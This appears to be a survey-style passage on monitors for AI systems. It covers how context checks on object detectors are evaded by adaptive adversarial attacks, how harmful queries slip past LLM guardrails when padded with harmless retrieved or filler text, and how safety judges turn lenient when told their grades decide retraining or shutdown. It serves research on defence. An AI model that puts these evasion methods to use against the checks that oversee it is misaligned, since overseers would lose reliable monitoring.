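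The explicit relations help more when false alarms have to be rare. In a test with 1,000 altered stop signs, the full system caught 54% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while the version with region features alone caught 33%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the full system caught 93% and the other version 91%. These rates are per region. If a picture has 20 clean regions and errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% per region means a false alarm in about 2% of pictures, and a rate of 1% means one in about 18%.

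The system generally works better in scenes with many objects, but as the number of objects grew, detection first fell or stayed level and then rose. Li and colleagues suggest that objects get smaller as a scene fills up, which weakens the evidence from overlapping regions, and that relations between objects make up for this only once there are enough of them.

A false label on one object can also make nearby objects look suspicious. In one example, the detector misread a horse, and the system raised an alarm about the unaltered person beside it. The researchers say this was rare.

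### A chair that passes as a dog

If a monitor checks whether a scene is coherent, an attacker can try to supply a coherent one. Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, studied this kind of attack using a simple check. It accepts a list of detections only if every pair of categories on the list has appeared together in at least one training picture.

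One of their photographs shows chairs and a dining table, and the attacker wants one chair to pass as a dog. An attack that gave the other objects random labels produced the labels dog, bus and bird, which the check rejected. Their own attack changed the second chair's label to dog and the table's to person, and the check accepted the result because two dogs and a person are a plausible combination.

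The attacker here adds a faint disturbance to the whole image file, including the chair. The changed surroundings only support the false label, so this is not strictly a context attack. The attacker never sees the defended system's answers and has only one attempt.

The table shows how often attacks produced the intended label and passed the check, at a medium strength of disturbance, on 500 PASCAL VOC photographs with two to six objects:

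| Labels the attacker aims for | Detector the attacker has | Three other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| False label for the target, random labels for the rest | 35.4% | 27.4–31.2% |
| False label for the target only | 66.2% | 34.2–37.8% |
| False label for the target, matching labels for the rest | 93.0% | 49.2–57.2% |

The middle row is a fairer baseline for matching labels, because random labels make a scene incoherent by themselves. Compared with the middle row, matching labels added 27 points on the detector the attacker had and 15 to 22 points on the others. Cai and colleagues instead stress the difference between the first and last rows.

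The middle row also shows how lenient the check is. Even when the attacker did not change the other labels, two-thirds of the attacks succeeded on the known detector. The basic check allows a pair of objects, such as a boat and a sofa, if they appear together in just one training picture. A stricter version can require a minimum number of such pictures.

A worse defect for a monitor is that this check on pairs can never detect a hidden object, the false negative that most attackers want. If every pair on a list is allowed, the remaining pairs are still allowed after one object disappears.

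The experiments assumed that attacker and defender used the same table of pairs, which Cai and colleagues list as a limitation. This may not be a large limitation, because an attacker could probably build a good substitute from public photographs. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, compared tables built from PASCAL VOC and COCO and found an average correlation of 0.90.

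The 2021 paper, presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, tested whether matching surroundings also help an attack on detectors that have no separate check. The attack altered or invented up to five "helper objects", such as a potted plant to make a television pass as a sofa. On PASCAL VOC, at a medium strength of disturbance, the average success rate against six detectors that the attacker did not have was 28.9% without helpers, 40.3% with random helpers and 45.7% with matching ones. Random helpers account for about two-thirds of the total gain, and making them match the scene added about five percentage points. Part of the gain from random helpers may reflect extra attempts, because the attacker added helpers one at a time and stopped on success.

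### Evading the learned check

The system in *Connecting the Dots* is harder to evade than a list of pairs because it examines features as well as labels. Yin, Li and colleagues, some of whom had helped build it, reported in *ADC* (WACV 2022) that attackers could evade it too. The researchers searched for disturbances that would fool the detector while keeping the auto-encoders' errors low.

They set the alarm threshold so that one in ten unaltered pictures would fail the check. The table multiplies their two published rates, the share of attacks that fooled the detector and the share of those that then passed the check:

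| Attack and photographs | Attacker ignores the check | Attacker adapts, whole picture | Attacker adapts, target region only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False label, PASCAL VOC | 19% | 80% | 59% |
| False label, COCO | 11% | 73% | 59% |
| Hidden object, PASCAL VOC | 30% | 86% | 79% |
| Hidden object, COCO | 11% | 69% | 74% |
| Invented object, PASCAL VOC | 39% | 66% | 33% |
| Invented object, COCO | 15% | 57% | 39% |

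The check is very useful against an attacker who ignores it, but of little use once the attacker adapts. On PASCAL VOC, it flagged 9.5% of the adapted false labels that fooled the detector, about the same as the rate for unaltered pictures (10%). It did only somewhat better on COCO, where it caught 16% of false labels and 24% of hidden objects.

The last two columns show how much the surroundings contributed. Altering the whole picture helped the attack a great deal with false labels and invented objects. It made little difference for hidden objects, and on COCO the attack did slightly better when it altered only the target's region. Yin and colleagues explain that removing an object seldom violates the context. An attacker who wants to hide an object therefore has little need to forge the surroundings.

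In one picture, the attack made the detector classify a car as a television and part of the car park as a table. Yin and colleagues had not specified the table. The search produced it because a table made the television more likely to pass the check.

Keeping the system's parameters secret gave limited protection. An attacker who knew only the design and trained a copy on similar photographs succeeded with 81% of false labels on PASCAL VOC and 64% on COCO.

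### Checking the layout

A list of labels leaves out where objects are and how large they are. A traffic light at the bottom of a street scene is suspicious even if traffic lights and cars often appear together. The attack in *GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, CVPR 2024) therefore looks for a real photograph with a similar arrangement of objects and uses its labels, so that the false scene also has a plausible layout.

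To measure success, they combined the check on pairs with a layout check, which requires enough of the detected objects to match the annotated objects in real photographs. The table gives the results on COCO when the attacker had the detector. The ranges cover three sets of false labels, from labels far in meaning from the objects in the picture to labels close to them.

| Attack | Passes the check on pairs | Also passes the layout check |
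|---|---|---|
| False label for the target only | 64–87% | 11–20% |
| The same false label for every object | 89–91% | 18% |
| Helper objects, from Cai and colleagues | 86–90% | 7–9% |
| GLOW | 85–89% | 20–22% |

The crude trick of giving every object the same label passed the check on pairs more often than any other attack. The layout check was much harder to fool. GLOW's success rate fell to about a fifth, and against detectors the attacker did not have, it fell from 21–35% to 2–4%.

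This comparison may make the layout check look better than it is. The main results give no false-alarm rate for it, and a check that rejects most attacks is of little use if it also rejects many ordinary pictures. The layout check was also tested against a less direct attack. Bao and colleagues planned a plausible layout and then tried to make the detector report it, whereas Yin and colleagues computed their disturbances to defeat the auto-encoders directly. However, people who compared the altered scenes preferred GLOW's to those of the helper-object attack 70% of the time in one setting and 58% in the other, so GLOW's layouts seem more natural.

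### What it costs to forge a scene

If an attacker can rewrite a whole scene, its coherence is weak evidence that nobody tampered with it. But the more labels the attacker has to change, the less likely the whole attack is to succeed. If an attack requires changing four labels, and each change succeeds 90% of the time independently of the others, all four succeed only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). This is consistent with the results on COCO, where Yin and colleagues' attack succeeded less often in pictures with more objects.

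The sum overstates the difficulty in one respect, because an attack can make the detector miss an object that does not fit. In an example from the 2022 paper by Cai and colleagues, an attack made the detector label a dog and a sofa as boats and miss a person and a cat. The remaining detections were consistent with each other, so the check passed them.

The extra work also depends on whether the attacker edits an image file or changes the physical scene. In a file, one faint disturbance can alter every object at once. In front of a camera, the attacker would have to prepare several objects so that their false labels appear together from the same viewpoint. These studies edited image files, so they did not test physical attacks. Printed patterns often fail even when they only need to cause one error, so forging a whole physical scene is probably much harder.

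The check also causes problems for the defender, because real scenes are sometimes odd. A knife in a nursery is unusual, and a monitor should report it. A monitor that discards unlikely detections would create the false negatives it is meant to prevent. Keeping the detection and raising an alarm avoids this, but someone then has to review every scene that is strange but genuine.

### Agreement between models

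Newer checks often compare two accounts of the same scene and leave aside whether the scene is plausible. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run an object detector alongside a segmentation model, which traces the outline of each object. Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap enough. With *m* matches, *n*₁ objects from one model and *n*₂ from the other, the consistency score simplifies to

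*C* = 2*m* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

A low score triggers the alarm. The researchers attacked one model at a time by adding faint disturbances to 1,000 driving photographs. All 30 pairs of models they tried had an AUC above 0.85, and the best pair reached 0.999. Surprisingly, similar models made the best pairs. An attack on one usually damaged the other too, but the two made different mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also built an attack that pushed both models towards the same wrong answer. For one pair, the average score was 0.91 on clean pictures and at most 0.10 when the attack targeted a single model. The new attack raised it to 0.52, but the AUC was still 0.95. Forcing the models to agree made the attack slightly less destructive, though both were still almost useless, with mAP scores of 1.2 and 2.7. Agreement seems harder to fake than the coherence the 2020 system measured, but a later attack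 may do better.

These attacks disrupt detections across the whole picture, which makes them easy to notice. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attacker then hides one object from the detector alone. *C* is then 18/19, or about 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean pictures. If both models miss the object, *C* is 1. A monitor that looks for one dangerous object would do better to investigate any disagreement about that object than to rely on a score for the whole picture.

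Agreement between two models also gives no protection when both make the same mistake. Ordinary scenery can mislead many detectors at once, so both models may miss an object in an unusual place.

### Vision-language models as checkers

A vision-language model could check a detection against broader knowledge of scenes. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, trained such models for driving tasks and explored running them in parallel with a car's existing vision system. Under attack, the accuracy of conventional networks fell by 33% to 74%, while that of the vision-language models fell by less than 8% on average. A second model is most useful as a check when it stays accurate during an attack on the first, but these figures do not measure how often a disagreement between the two would reveal the attack.

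*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measures how strongly an image matches each of a large collection of general descriptions. A small classifier then checks these matches for unusual patterns. The classifier kept much of its accuracy on kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

The *ORIC* tests by Li and colleagues showed that vision-language models can miss objects that do not suit their surroundings, so a monitor that uses such a model to check whether objects belong in a scene could overlook the object it should flag. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) states that existing anomaly detectors based on these models look for local defects and do not model whether a normal-looking object fits the scene.

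More training examples might help. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, used an image generator to replace objects in COCO photographs, producing 97,722 pictures with labels for whether each new object fits the scene. They also used context to improve existing fake-image detectors without retraining the detectors. But vision-language models supplied the labels, so a checker trained on them could learn those models' mistakes.

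### Several cameras and other sensors

When two models read the same picture, an attacker who alters it changes the input to both, whereas separate sensors have less input in common. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on self-driving cars, counted consistency checks in six of nine defences, making them the most common type. One of the six compared the objects found by a pair of stereo cameras with those found by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) recommends extending such comparisons to maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors.

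A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from a camera does not change the distances that lidar measures, so lidar still detects something the size of a person in the road. If a monitor compares the two sensors, the attacker has to fool both at the same moment, each in a different way. This comparison can also catch a hidden object, which checking whether a list of labels is plausible cannot do. But it works only for properties that both sensors can measure. Chen and colleagues point out that only the camera can read a traffic sign, so lidar could confirm that a sign is there but not what is written on it.

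## Safety filters that read retrieved documents

Unlike the monitors in the previous cases, which judged pictures, guardrails judge text. Some of the text around their target may come from the operator's own software, such as the documents that a RAG system adds to a query. She et al. measured how often adding harmless Wikipedia passages changes a guardrail's verdict. A search program picked the passages because they resembled the query, not to deceive the guardrail, so the study shows a weakness rather than an attack.

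### One query, two verdicts

She and her colleagues gathered 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and split English Wikipedia into about 28 million passages of at least 1,000 characters. For each query, they used a keyword search to find the five best-matching passages and a standard template to put them in front of the query. Each guardrail then judged each query twice, once alone and once with the passages.

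Three of the five guardrails were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The other two, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, are general-purpose OpenAI models prompted to do the same job. All five ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so chance should explain few of the changes.

Output guardrails need a slightly different comparison, because documents also change a language model's answer, which is the text the guardrail judges. To keep the answer constant, She et al. had eight language models answer the queries with the passages included, which gave 54,179 answers. Each guardrail then judged every answer twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages.

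Let *x* be a query, *x*ᴿᴬᴳ the same query with the passages, and *g* the guardrail's verdict. The flip rate is

FR = |{*x* : *g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*ᴿᴬᴳ)}| / |dataset|,

where the bars count the items in a set. For answers, *g*(*x*, *y*) and *g*(*x*ᴿᴬᴳ, *y*) take the place of the two verdicts, with the same answer *y* in both. With ℓ for the true label, the share of negative flips among all flips is

negative share = |{*x* : *g*(*x*) = ℓ and *g*(*x*ᴿᴬᴳ) ≠ ℓ}| / |{*x* : *g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*ᴿᴬᴳ)}|.

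All the queries in the main test are harmful, so a negative flip there is a query that the guardrail catches when it reads the query alone but misses when it also reads the passages.

### How many harmful queries got through

The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on queries on average, and 72% of those flips were negative. The flip rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards, had the highest rate, and about 90% of its flips were negative. Out of 1,000 harmful queries, it would change its verdict on about 240:

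- 240 × 0.9 = 216 go from caught to missed.
- 240 × 0.1 = 24 go from missed to caught.

The passages therefore let 192 more harmful queries through than before.

The average of 72% probably understates the harm across all five guardrails. She and colleagues also report that the share of harmful queries missed rose by 7.3 percentage points on average. Negative and positive flips together make up 10.9% of the queries, and negative flips must exceed positive ones by 7.3 percentage points, so about 9.1% of the queries flipped for the worse and 1.8% for the better. That makes about 83% of the flips negative. The 72% figure may come from averaging the five guardrails' shares equally, which gives Llama Guard 4 no extra weight for its many flips.

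### Answers to the queries

Verdicts on answers flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, with a range of 5% to 15%. The answers had no labels, so She and colleagues labelled a sample of 200 flips by hand and found that 63.5% were negative. The percentages for each guardrail fit samples of 30 flips on answers to harmful queries and 10 on answers to harmless ones:

| Output guardrail | Negative share, answers to harmful queries | Negative share, answers to harmless queries |
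|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 57% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80% | 70% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 73% | 40% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 77% | 30% |

With so few flips in each cell, the differences between guardrails are uncertain. A negative flip on an answer can also be a false alarm, because the guardrail may flag a language model's refusal of a harmful query.

A guardrail that resists added text when judging queries may not resist it when judging answers. GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest flip rate on queries but the highest on answers. Llama Guard 4 had the highest on queries but the lowest of the three Llama Guards on answers. Flip rates also varied with the model that wrote the answer. Answers from Google's Gemma-7B gave Llama Guard 2 and 4 their lowest flip rates and GPT-oss-20B its highest.

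### A push towards "safe"

A high share of negative flips does not by itself show that harmless text makes a guardrail more lenient. Suppose a guardrail catches 90 of 100 harmful queries, and the added text reverses one verdict in ten at random. On average, nine correct verdicts become wrong and one wrong verdict becomes correct, so 90% of the flips are negative even though the text does not bias the guardrail towards "safe".

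Harmless queries help to separate the two explanations. If a guardrail clears most of them when they come alone, random reversals should mostly create false alarms. She and colleagues tested 1,569 harmless queries and found that adding retrieved passages changed about 14% of the verdicts. Most of these changes were corrections, in which the guardrail flagged the query alone but cleared it with the passages. This suggests that the passages push verdicts towards "safe", which corrects errors on harmless queries but causes them on harmful ones. But the queries came from test sets designed to provoke false alarms. If a guardrail wrongly flagged more than half of them when they came alone, random reversals could produce mostly corrections.

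A larger test from 2026 gives better evidence. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, surrounded harmful and harmless texts with Wikipedia passages until the whole reached a set length, from 256 to about 32,000 words. They tested 15 guardrails, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. The table shows five of them:

| Guardrail | Harmful texts caught, 256 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words | Harmless texts passed, 256 words | 32,000 words |
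|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 92.6% | 98.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |

Across all 15 guardrails, the share of harmful texts caught fell by 50 points on average. Eleven also passed more of the harmless texts at the greatest length than at the shortest. Random reversals of verdicts cannot explain this, because they would have lowered the share of harmless texts that Llama Guard 3 passed, and that share rose from 92% to 98%. ShieldGemma was the extreme case and passed every text, harmful or harmless. The remaining four guardrails often gave no readable verdict on the longest inputs, and the researchers counted each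 of those as an error.

General-purpose language models behave similarly. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three of them to find the harmful sentences in numbered lists. When LLaMA-3 judged the sentences in one collection one at a time, it flagged 71% of them, although only 38% were hate speech. When it judged them in lists, the share it flagged was closer to 38%, but it missed more of the harmful sentences.

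For answers, the guardrails' verdicts shifted much less clearly in one direction. She and colleagues found that 46.5% of the flips went from safe to unsafe, so the two directions were nearly balanced. Their harmless passages were part of the query, and the answer stayed in one piece. Chen and colleagues instead put harmless filler around the answer, and the guardrails missed many more harmful answers.

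### How much text it takes, and where

One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. The flip rate usually rose only slightly as She and colleagues increased the number of passages from one to ten. GPT-oss-20B changed the most as an output guardrail, from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight. The rate for the others rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

Chen and colleagues found much larger losses as the text grew, but the two results may be compatible. A 20-word query falls from 100% of the text to about 11% when one passage of 1,000 characters is added, 2% with five passages and 1% with ten, so the first passage causes most of the dilution. Ten passages also total perhaps two thousand words, far fewer than the longest texts Chen and colleagues tested.

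The position of the harmful text may matter too. The query always came last in the tests by She and colleagues, while Chen and colleagues tried five positions. Guardrails caught harmful prompts more often at the beginning or end of the text than in the middle. The gap was 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at about 16,000. Harmful answers were easiest to catch at the beginning, as harmful sentences generally were in the tests by Ghorbanpour and Fraser. An attacker who can put text on both sides of a harmful query may therefore hide it better than a RAG template that leaves it at the end.

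The content of the passages had a modest effect that varied by guardrail. When She and colleagues replaced the search results with random passages, Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models flipped less often on queries, while Llama Guard 4 flipped more often and Llama Guard 2 slightly more often. On answers, four of the five guardrails flipped less, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Searching by meaning instead of keywords also reduced the flips for most guardrails but didn't eliminate them.

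Chen and colleagues found that relevance had the opposite effect. Guardrails caught 1.7 to 4.5 points more harmful texts, depending on length, when the surrounding passages were on a related topic. They suggest that related passages keep the guardrail sensitive to the risk. The two studies used different search methods and lengths, and both effects are small, so relevance does not seem to be the main cause of the problem. The problem also occurs without Wikipedia text. With conversations, computer code or Chinese text as filler, six guardrails still caught 33 to 41 points fewer harmful texts at 32,000 words than at 256.

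### Why harmless text changes the verdict

She and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that a guardrail is itself a language model trained or instructed to judge plain queries and answers, so it may fail on inputs that look different. The second is that relevant passages distract the guardrail from the query or answer it should judge. The researchers did not test either explanation directly, and the second fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' results on related passages.

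A second set of long inputs provides more evidence for dilution. Chen and colleagues built it by repeating the harmful text until it filled the full length. These inputs are as long and as unusual as the others, but they contain nothing harmless. Detection fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,000, whereas with harmless filler it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. Length alone therefore seems to account for about 18 of the 51 points lost, and the harmless text for most of the rest.

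They then looked inside six guardrails. These use attention, so filler can draw attention away from the harmful text, much as a corner patch drew it away from the rest of the picture in DETR. As the length grew from 256 to 32,000 words, the attention weight on the harmful text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and the guardrail's score for "unsafe" fell relative to its score for "safe". With repeated harmful text, neither change occurred consistently.

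Chen and colleagues also hid parts of the long inputs from the guardrails. Detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when only the harmful text was visible. It was only 24.0% when the visible part was an equal amount of random filler, so shortening the input did not help by itself. The researchers consider the evidence consistent with dilution but not strict proof of causation, because other factors could affect both attention and verdicts.

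This account fits the missed queries, but it does not explain the flips from safe to unsafe, which made up almost half of the flips on answers.

### When somebody writes the harmless text on purpose

Someone who sends a harmful query can usually add harmless text to it. An attack on language models called NINJA places a harmful request inside a long harmless text written by another model. Chen and colleagues ran 960 such inputs through six guardrails. The guardrails caught 65% on average, from 35% for one version of NVIDIA's NemotronGuard to 92.5% for the strict setting of Qwen3Guard. They caught fewer as the text grew longer.

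NINJA was meant to get past the safety training of the language model behind the guardrail. An attacker who chose the surrounding text to mislead the guardrail itself might do better, especially with many attempts. The studies described here do not measure how much better.

### Telling the guardrail to ignore the documents

In many RAG systems, the operator can avoid the problem for queries by running the input guardrail before the software adds the documents, so that the guardrail checks only what the user wrote. But this leaves the documents unscreened, and it does not help if the user added the harmless text.

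She and colleagues instead told the guardrails that the input might contain retrieved documents, which they should ignore. This instruction reduced flips for three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails, but it often raised the share of remaining flips that went from caught to missed. A lower flip rate can therefore overstate the improvement. For example, if the instruction cut flips from 10% to 8% of harmful queries but raised the share going from caught to missed from 70% to 85%, the proportion of harmful queries that flip from caught to missed would fall only from 7.0% to 6.8%.

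To follow the instruction, a guardrail has to separate two things that arrive in one message. Irrelevant text is sometimes easier to ignore. Definitions that belonged to other requests had little effect on the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested.

### More reasoning

A guardrail that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict could first identify the query and then judge only the query. When She et al. set GPT-oss-120B to reason more, its flip rate fell by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on answers. GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so they did not report its results.

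GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a guardrail built on GPT-oss-20B that explains its verdicts, had the smallest drop in performance in the long-text tests. GuardReasoner and NVIDIA's NemotronReasoning also explain their verdicts, but the share of harmful texts they caught was 44 and 63 percentage points lower, respectively, at 32,000 words than at 256.

Reasoning may not even improve ordinary moderation. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared guardrails trained with and without written reasoning, keeping everything else fixed, and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. A small 395-million-parameter classifier reached an average F1 of 82.9 on public benchmarks with about a hundredth of the computation. The paper notes that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. Inputs full of irrelevant documents could be one of the harder cases.

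### Judging the text in pieces

A more direct remedy for dilution is to cut the input into short pieces, judge each one alone and flag the whole input if any piece is unsafe. Like the masked copies in ObjectSeeker, this gives the monitor at least one view in which misleading surroundings have little influence. Chen and colleagues tried pieces of 64 to 512 words. On inputs of 32,000 words, splitting them into 128-word pieces raised the average F1 of six guardrails from 40.2 to 77.4.

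The drawback is false alarms, because every piece is another chance to make one. If a guardrail wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless pieces, and the errors are independent, it will flag a harmless text of 256 pieces with probability

1 − 0.997²⁵⁶ = 54%.

The measured false-alarm rate for 256 pieces was 57.7%. Ordinary documents could produce even more, because before building the test, Chen and colleagues removed every passage that any of several guardrails flagged.

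They reduced the problem by choosing the size of the pieces according to the length of the input, and by cutting up only inputs that the guardrail had passed as a whole. They compared this with a second method, which leaves the text whole but sharpens the attention in the parts of the network that focus most on harmful text:

| Method, average of six guardrails | F1 | Harmless texts flagged | Text processed, compared with one ordinary check |
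|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1 |
| Judging in pieces | 82.0 | 29.4% | 1.4 to 2.9 times |
| Sharpened attention | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.5 to 1.8 times |

Judging in pieces can be used with almost any guardrail, while sharpening requires access to the model's internals. How much judging in pieces helps depends on the guardrail. PolyGuard, which already handled moderately long texts well, gained nothing on average across five tests, while two NemotronGuard versions gained 40 points.

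Flagging a text because of one suspicious piece also ignores any evidence in the rest that the piece is harmless, as when a news report quotes a threat. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) first identifies how the segments of a long text relate to one another, for instance whether one explains another, and then combines the guardrail's scores for the segments according to these relations. The method improved detection on long texts across several guardrails and significantly reduced false alarms, without further training.

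## Language models as safety judges

Developers often use LLM judges to test how safe other language models are, because there are too many answers for people to read. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what consequences their grades would have, whereas the passages added in the guardrail tests were unrelated to judging.

### Telling a judge what its grades will do

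Gupta and colleagues collected 1,520 answers before any judging began and gave the same answers to three judges. Some answers were helpful and harmless, some were polite refusals and some were overtly harmful. The rest were borderline answers that a language model had written to be subtly harmful or misleading.

Each judge graded every answer under four system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. One prompt said nothing about consequences. The others added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The table shows the share of answers flagged as unsafe for requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests:

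| Answers and judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| Borderline, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| Borderline, DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Overtly harmful, Qwen2.5-72B | 96.0% | 94.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Overtly harmful, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.5% | 69.8% | 73.1% | 74.0% |
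| Overtly harmful, DeepSeek-V3 | 86.7% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 81.3% |

The researchers emphasise the drop from 33.1% to 23.3%, which came when they mentioned release. They had expected this to make judges stricter. Shifts on overtly harmful answers were smaller and went in both directions.

A shift towards "safe" can correct a mistake. The researchers made the borderline answers ambiguous on purpose, so some of the verdicts that changed may originally have been wrong. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 10.0% of harmless answers to HarmBench requests without the addition and 7.3% with it.

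### How firm the shift is

Gupta and colleagues base their claim of general leniency on 72 comparisons, covering three judges, four kinds of answer, three added messages and two collections of requests. They report that 58 comparisons showed either no change or a shift towards "safe", and that this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Their detailed results give 56, made up of 46 shifts towards "safe" and 10 with no change, while the other 16 shifted towards "unsafe". Counting the unchanged comparisons as lenient inflates the result, but without them 46 out of 62 still shifted towards "safe", well above half.

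A more serious problem is that the test treats the comparisons as independent. The three messages share one baseline, so if a judge happened to flag unusually many answers in the baseline run, it looks lenient in all three comparisons. Averaging the three shifts for each baseline leaves 17 shifts towards "safe", five towards "unsafe" and two zeros. If these averages were independent, chance would produce at least 17 shifts towards "safe" out of the 22 nonzero shifts about 0.8% of the time. But they aren't independent either, because the three judges graded the same answers.

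The effect also depends heavily on the collection. On HarmBench, 30 comparisons moved towards "safe" and three towards "unsafe", with an average shift of 2.7 points towards "safe". On WildGuard, the numbers were 16 and 13, and the average shift was only 0.5 points. The significance test left out a third collection, MT-Bench, where 13 comparisons moved towards "safe" and 14 towards "unsafe". The paper's summary gives average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and message across HarmBench and WildGuard, but its detailed results give 0.3 to 2.6.

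Verdicts can also change when the prompt stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran identical prompts several times at temperature zero, and two runs disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the judge. At the upper rate, about 10 of 150 verdicts would change between runs. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the net shift would typically be about √10, or three verdicts (two percentage points). Many of the 72 shifts are no larger than that. The 9.8-point drop exceeds it, but that drop is the largest of the 72 and came from the only judge run at a temperature above zero, where verdicts vary more.

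The experiment also did not test a neutral message of the same length. The added text described the evaluation as well as its consequences, and all three messages tended to push verdicts the same way, even though one offered a reward and two threatened a penalty. The researchers suggest that training has made the judges avoid conflict. The judges may instead have reacted to something the messages had in common, such as the mention of an important evaluation. Extra text alone does not always make judges lenient. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and reviewers' notes to a safety policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly towards "unsafe".

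*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence that judges react to information about the grading itself. The researchers told eight judges that a text was a revision with an earlier score, which they had drawn at random from below the pass mark. The judges graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Seven judges' average grades fell by 0.03 to 0.71 points, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The researchers collected 185,271 valid grades but calculated the uncertainty by resampling the 20 texts, because repeated grades of one text are not independent.

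An outsider normally cannot add the message about consequences to a judge's system prompt, so the main risk comes from operators who add such details themselves. An outsider might still influence a judge through other text it reads. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges a false note about the work they were judging. The note had the most effect in the system prompt or in a final user message, and about half as much partway through the record of the work.

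### What the written reasoning leaves out

A reader could catch a context effect by reading a judge's reasoning if the judge wrote down everything that influenced its verdict. Of Gupta's three judges, only DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote out its reasoning before giving its verdict. The researchers searched this reasoning for words and phrases about retraining, shutdown, release and consequences in general, and found none. They concluded that reading a judge's reasoning cannot reveal this bias.

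A keyword search cannot establish that much, because a judge can refer to the message in other words. Exactly zero matches is also an odd result, because the list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear occasionally in thousands of passages about harmful requests. A fault in the search or missing reasoning text would also produce zero matches. The paper reports 4,560 passages, but the numbers in its detailed results add up to 3,460.

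Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much the answer depends on the method. Twelve reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Young took the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that option and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint:

| Method | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
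| Text patterns only | 74.4% |
| Text patterns, then a panel of language models | 82.6% |
| One language model asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

For the full-sized DeepSeek-R1, matching text patterns alone found an acknowledgement in 91.6% of cases. So reasoning models can mention outside influences very often, although a hint about the answer is more directly useful to them than a remark about consequences. Mentioning a hint is different from admitting that it decided the answer. When the hint was somebody's stated opinion, the second method counted 883 cases as acknowledged that the third did not, while the third counted only two that the second did not.

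*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of silent influence. Six judges chose the better of two texts and gave a one-line reason. The researchers swapped made-up labels on the texts, such as the year of writing or whether the author was an expert. The year labels shifted the choices of all six judges on two collections of texts, but most judges never mentioned them. The exceptions were Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, which mentioned the year in 46% and 57% of their reasons on factual answers, but in 0% and 5% on creative writing. Longer reasoning might have revealed more.

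Sometimes the influence is visible even though the judge never mentions it. Brown and colleagues studied judges that could inspect files and run tests to check the work of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. The false note said that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge. It overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In 67% of these errors for one Claude judge and 75% for another, the judge checked the work, wrote down the correct conclusion and then gave the note's verdict. A reader could catch such cases by comparing the judge's findings with its verdict.

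### Sensitivity and steerability

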